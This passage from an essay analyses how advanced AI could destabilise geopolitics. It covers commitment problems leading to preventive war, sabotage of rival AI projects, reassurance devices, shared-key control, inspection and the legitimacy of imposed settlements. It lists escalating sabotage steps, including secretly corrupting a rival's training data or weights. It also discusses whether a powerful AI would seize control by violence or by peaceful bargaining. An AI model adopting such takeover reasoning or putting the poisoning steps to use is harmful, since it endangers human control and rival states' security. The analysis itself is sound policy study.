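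Then the leader's technology matures and the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.1. The leader can now expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will concede at most 0.2. It may have sincerely promised 0.4 a year earlier, but it now gains by demanding new terms. A rival that expects this can get 0.4 by fighting today or at most 0.2 by waiting, so it attacks now unless somebody can guarantee it at least 0.4.

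This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. The political scientist Robert Powell published an analysis of such problems in 2006. In this example, the rival attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. The fall is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2.

| Situation | What the rival expects from war now | Most the leader would concede later | Could waiting be better for the rival? |
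|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| War costs each side 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The rival's chance falls only to 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Breaking its promise would cost the leader a further 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes |

The second row shows that nuclear weapons can keep the peace if they stay effective. But if the new technology would also cut the leader's cost of war from 0.3 to 0.05, the leader would later concede only 0.15, and the rival would again do better to attack immediately.

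A real rival would not know that its chances were about to collapse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things it might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival ("trampling"). Suppose the rival's chances stay at 0.5 if any of these is false and fall to 0.2 if all three are true. Waiting is the better choice as long as the probability that all three are true is below one in three. A rival that thinks each is 70 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, puts that probability at 34 per cent and attacks. If it lowers just one estimate to 65 per cent, the probability falls to 32 per cent and it waits. No government estimates probabilities this precisely, but the example shows why a leader might prevent a war without removing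 every doubt about its intentions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or may have no reliable way to destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and his co-authors think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

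A government might be blamed for a lead that it does not control. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated this private company's achievement as a measure of American state power.

### Sabotage instead of war

A rival that wants to avoid a war could try to keep its chances from falling in the first place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them dominance, and that the fear of sabotage will discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could escalate in steps:

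1. Spies read the messages of a rival developer's staff to find out what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of a data centre.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists by default, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, a disloyal employee could damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to say in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals can leave everyday AI services alone. They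 do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

Nuclear deterrence is a threat to respond to an unmistakable act, but a saboteur has to act before a rival's AI becomes too strong, and nobody knows where that point is. The saboteur may attack a company that was only training a better chatbot, or wait so long that the sabotage fails.

Secrecy also works against deterrence. If a sabotaged training run seems to have failed by itself, the leader loses time but isn't warned against trying again. Open attacks give a clearer warning but are more likely to start a war. After either kind of attack, the leader may be able to resume from a saved copy at another site. If each attack delays the leader by three months, a rival has to keep attacking, while the leader's better AI may be strengthening its defences. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Sabotage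 looks more useful for gaining time than for enforcing a permanent balance.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do to convince others that it would not trample them. In the example, a leader that promises others 0.4 of the prize keeps 0.6 if it honors the promise, but would get 0.8 by going to war. The promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 0.2 of the prize.

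They describe two difficulties. First, AI may make today's penalties trivial. If the prize grows tenfold, a penalty fixed in today's dollars is only a tenth as large relative to the prize. Second, a new president may not want the same things as the one who made the promise, and even the president who made it may change his mind once nobody can resist him.

Some familiar ways of showing good faith work badly here. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at risk, but American voters may not punish a president for cheating an adversary, and a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation can tolerate a bad reputation. Spending a large sum up front proves little, because an aggressive leader would spend it too, and has more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready.

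A deposit that the leader would lose only by breaking its promise is more convincing. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. The United States might try to seize them by force, but would have to do so at the same moment as the attack. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI would not make them more plentiful.

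The leader could also give up the means to attack. In 1987 Drexler discussed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. Rivals would have to be sure that the weapons had this limit, that they made up most of the arsenal, and that their owner could not trick the weapons into detecting a false attack. A missile that switched itself off on entering a rival's airspace would be easier to check, because it would only need to detect its own location. A switch could also automatically cut the power to American military data centres if the United States struck first, though a rival might fake evidence of a strike to trigger it.

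None of these devices is close to use. For the near future, Patell and Guest propose a combination of weaker measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Some of these could backfire. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were about to appear. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a rival would be very hard to reassure if it were certain that the leader would gain the advantage and had hostile intent.

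The United States and China had begun to talk by then. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Ben Berkowitz reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents.

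The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that new American restrictions on AI chips were testing the truce.

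An alert channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not show either side what the other's best systems could do or add a penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence of intent, but they think regular meetings help governments notice when intentions are changing and prepare for stronger commitments.

### Why a leader might share

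Peace does not guarantee the others a good share of control. In the example, a rival that waits and is too weak to fight may get a share anywhere between 0 and 0.2. But the leader could have its own reasons to be more generous.

A leader has several reasons to let other societies govern themselves. It can gain from trading with them, since even the best machines are limited in number and others can do the less valuable work. It also avoids most of the enormous cost of occupying them. Its citizens or officials may think it wrong to conquer people who have done them no harm.

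Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, has questioned whether a powerful AI would take over by violence. In posts on the EA Forum, he argued that war is wasteful and risky, and that agents with different goals can usually do better by trading and compromising within a system of laws. AIs with different goals would have reason to want their property protected from one another, so they might hesitate to destroy the laws that also protect humans.

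The commitment model supports Barnett's claim that war is wasteful, but it gives little reason to expect a compromise to favor humans. If humans had a 1% chance of winning a war, and fighting it would set the AI back by the equivalent of 1% of the contested resources, the AI would concede at most 2% of them. A group of AIs could also respect one another's property and nobody else's, as colonial powers often did. Barnett's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that there would be a war than to doubt that humans would lose nearly everything peacefully.

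Two per cent might still be a great deal. In a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that AI could expand the world's resources so much that groups with conflicting aims would all do far better by cooperating than by fighting over shares. The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose the leader has 1 unit of wealth today and everyone else combined also has 1 unit. If they cooperate, the total grows and they split it equally. If the leader instead tries to take 95 per cent of the larger total, it either succeeds or ends up with the 1 unit it started with. The table gives the highest risk of failure at which the attempt would still be worthwhile.

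| What the leader wants | Wealth grows 4 times | Wealth grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit equally valuable | 55% | 47% |
| More, but each doubling is worth the same as the last | 32% | 9% |

The second leader becomes much more cautious as the surplus grows, because sharing would give it a thousand times its present wealth and taking almost everything would less than double that. The first leader becomes hardly any more cautious. If the risk of failure were only 1 per cent, however, both would try to take almost everything, so Drexler's argument is weakest when the leader's advantage is greatest.

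With a large surplus, the leader could also be generous while giving up only a small share of the total. Suppose the leader and everyone else each hold half of today's wealth. If total wealth grew a thousandfold and the leader took 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent would still be 20 times what everyone else has today. A leader that cared only slightly about other people might leave them that much.

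### Why it might keep control

Wealth can grow for everyone, but security and status depend partly on having more than others. A government might welcome a rival's growing wealth but still refuse to let the rival become as strong as itself. Some goals also have no natural limit. A movement trying to convert every person, or an AI with the goal of using as much matter as possible for its own purpose, would value the last 5 per cent of people or matter as much as the first.

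The leader may be most reluctant to share the technology itself. It could send a poor country medicines, houses and solar panels and lose almost nothing. A factory that made these things would help the country more, but could also be used to make weapons. If the leader gives away only the products, the recipients become richer but more dependent on the leader, which can stop the deliveries in a dispute.

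Even if a leader keeps other research secret, it has a selfish reason to publish research on keeping AI under control, because no country wants its rival's AI to escape. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful to the military, so sharing it may still need some care.

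How much there is to hold back depends on how the technology develops. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, sets out five stages, each of which adds an assumption to the one before:

1. Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want them, which allows better computers, sensors and perhaps medical implants.
2. General-purpose factories replace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers replaced most special-purpose signal processors.
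3. Small general-purpose factories in or near people's homes make most goods.
4. These factories become so cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do, and most of a product's cost is in its design, marketing and regulation.
5. A factory can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson expects one commercial or military power to gain a large and sudden cost advantage only at the fifth stage, when factories can copy themselves. The size of that advantage depends on how expensive manufacturing was just before. If the fourth stage has already arrived, copying may make things only slightly cheaper, and rivals will have cheap factories of their own. If copying comes first, the leader may go from ordinary factories to nearly unlimited ones in a single step, provided it has designs ready to use.

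At the third stage, a company that owned the standards for home factories could dominate the economy as Microsoft and Intel once did, and governments could deal with it through taxes and competition law. But if the fifth stage arrived suddenly, the commitment problem would return, because the rivals' chances of winning could collapse before anyone had agreed on anything.

### What could make a division last

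A division of control that everyone likes today can still fail if one side later becomes able to overturn it. One remedy is to have several parties share control of the same machine, so that none can use it alone. Suppose five governments each hold a key to a powerful AI system. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to misuse it, and the same chance of blocking a proper use.

| Keys needed to use the system | Chance that enough holders agree to misuse it | Chance that holders block a proper use |
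|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys gives fairly good protection against both dangers, but allies often decide together, and three governments acting together can shut out the other two. The keys control only this system, and the country that hosts the computers might break the locks or build another system without them. Patell and Guest point out that AI can help to develop its successors, so a guarantee about one generation is of little use unless it also covers the next.

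The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Treder and Phoenix founded in 2002, wanted to put nanofactories under international administration. Phoenix and Treder argued in 2003 that the safest course might be a single development programme that would then distribute nanofactories widely, with built-in limits on what they could make. They thought several competing programmes would make an arms race and an uncontrolled release more likely. People who could get plenty of safe products from restricted factories would also have less reason to build unrestricted ones. Phoenix proposed that the administration handle security, commerce and information separately, because he thought each needed different rules.

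This plan would spread the benefits of nanofactories while keeping the most dangerous ability in one place. But whoever could remove the limits would have the decisive capability that the plan was meant to keep from any single country. The leading country would also have to hand over its lead. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy had the same difficulty.

Inspection lets each side keep its own machines and check what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a laboratory and report only whether it had obeyed the rules, without revealing any secrets. But inspectors have to establish both that the systems they know about are harmless and that there are no others. They also have to be quick. If a secret factory could be in any of 1,000 buildings and they searched 100 a month, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in the first month. A one-kilogram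 factory that doubled daily could reach a million tonnes by the end of that month, given enough energy and materials. Inspection is much more promising for AI that needs huge data centres, though Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

The parties could instead spread the capability so that no one is far enough ahead to dictate terms. Each could then defend its own share without relying on anyone else's promises. But the risk of disaster grows with the number of owners. If each of ten owners has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. The balance may also not last, since fast-growing technologies can turn a small lead into a large one, and each owner may be tempted to strike before a rival pulls ahead.

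The leading country's constitution could forbid a first strike without the legislature's approval, or let foreigners challenge the country's orders in court. Such limits could be useful if judges and soldiers enforced them, but the country's own citizens could change them without asking anyone abroad. The wording of the limits also matters. A 2014 American bill would have required consultation with Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. Patell and Guest note that an attack carried out by machines in one afternoon might meet neither condition.

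These arrangements would probably work better together. Inspectors could look for systems outside shared control, and dispersed weapons would give others some means of responding if the inspectors found one. But the inspectors would still have to discover cheating early enough for the others to act before the cheater won.

### The power to impose a settlement and the right to

A leader might be able to impose a better settlement than the others could negotiate. It could end wars, stop the spread of dangerous weapons and give everyone enough to eat. But even a very good plan would not by itself entitle the leader to impose it.

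In *Not Taking Over the World* (2008), Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's charge that he was trying to take over the world. He asked what Hanson would do if someone gave him unlimited power and he wanted to avoid ruling. Doing nothing would not free him of responsibility, because anyone who could stop a famine without sacrificing anything and chose not to would share the blame for it. Giving the power to someone else is also a decision about who will rule.

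This is a good argument that great power brings responsibility, but it does not show that the powerful have the right to decide everything. Suppose a village floods and only one person has a boat. She should rescue her neighbours, and she may have to decide whom to pick up first without holding a vote. When the water goes down, she has no right to run the village, even if she would run it well.

A leader could argue that an emergency entitles it to act without anyone's consent. If a rival was about to release a weapon that could kill billions, using force to stop it might be justified. That would justify stopping the weapon, and perhaps watching for another, but not choosing the rival's government or taking its land. The leader would also be judging its own claim, and it would benefit from finding that the emergency had not ended.

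People could consent to a leader's settlement after it has been imposed. The Allies imposed new institutions on West Germany and Japan, whose people then elected governments that could keep or change those institutions. But people can give this kind of consent only if they can also refuse it. If the leader keeps the power to overrule them, even a large vote in favour may show only that they know the consequences of voting against it.
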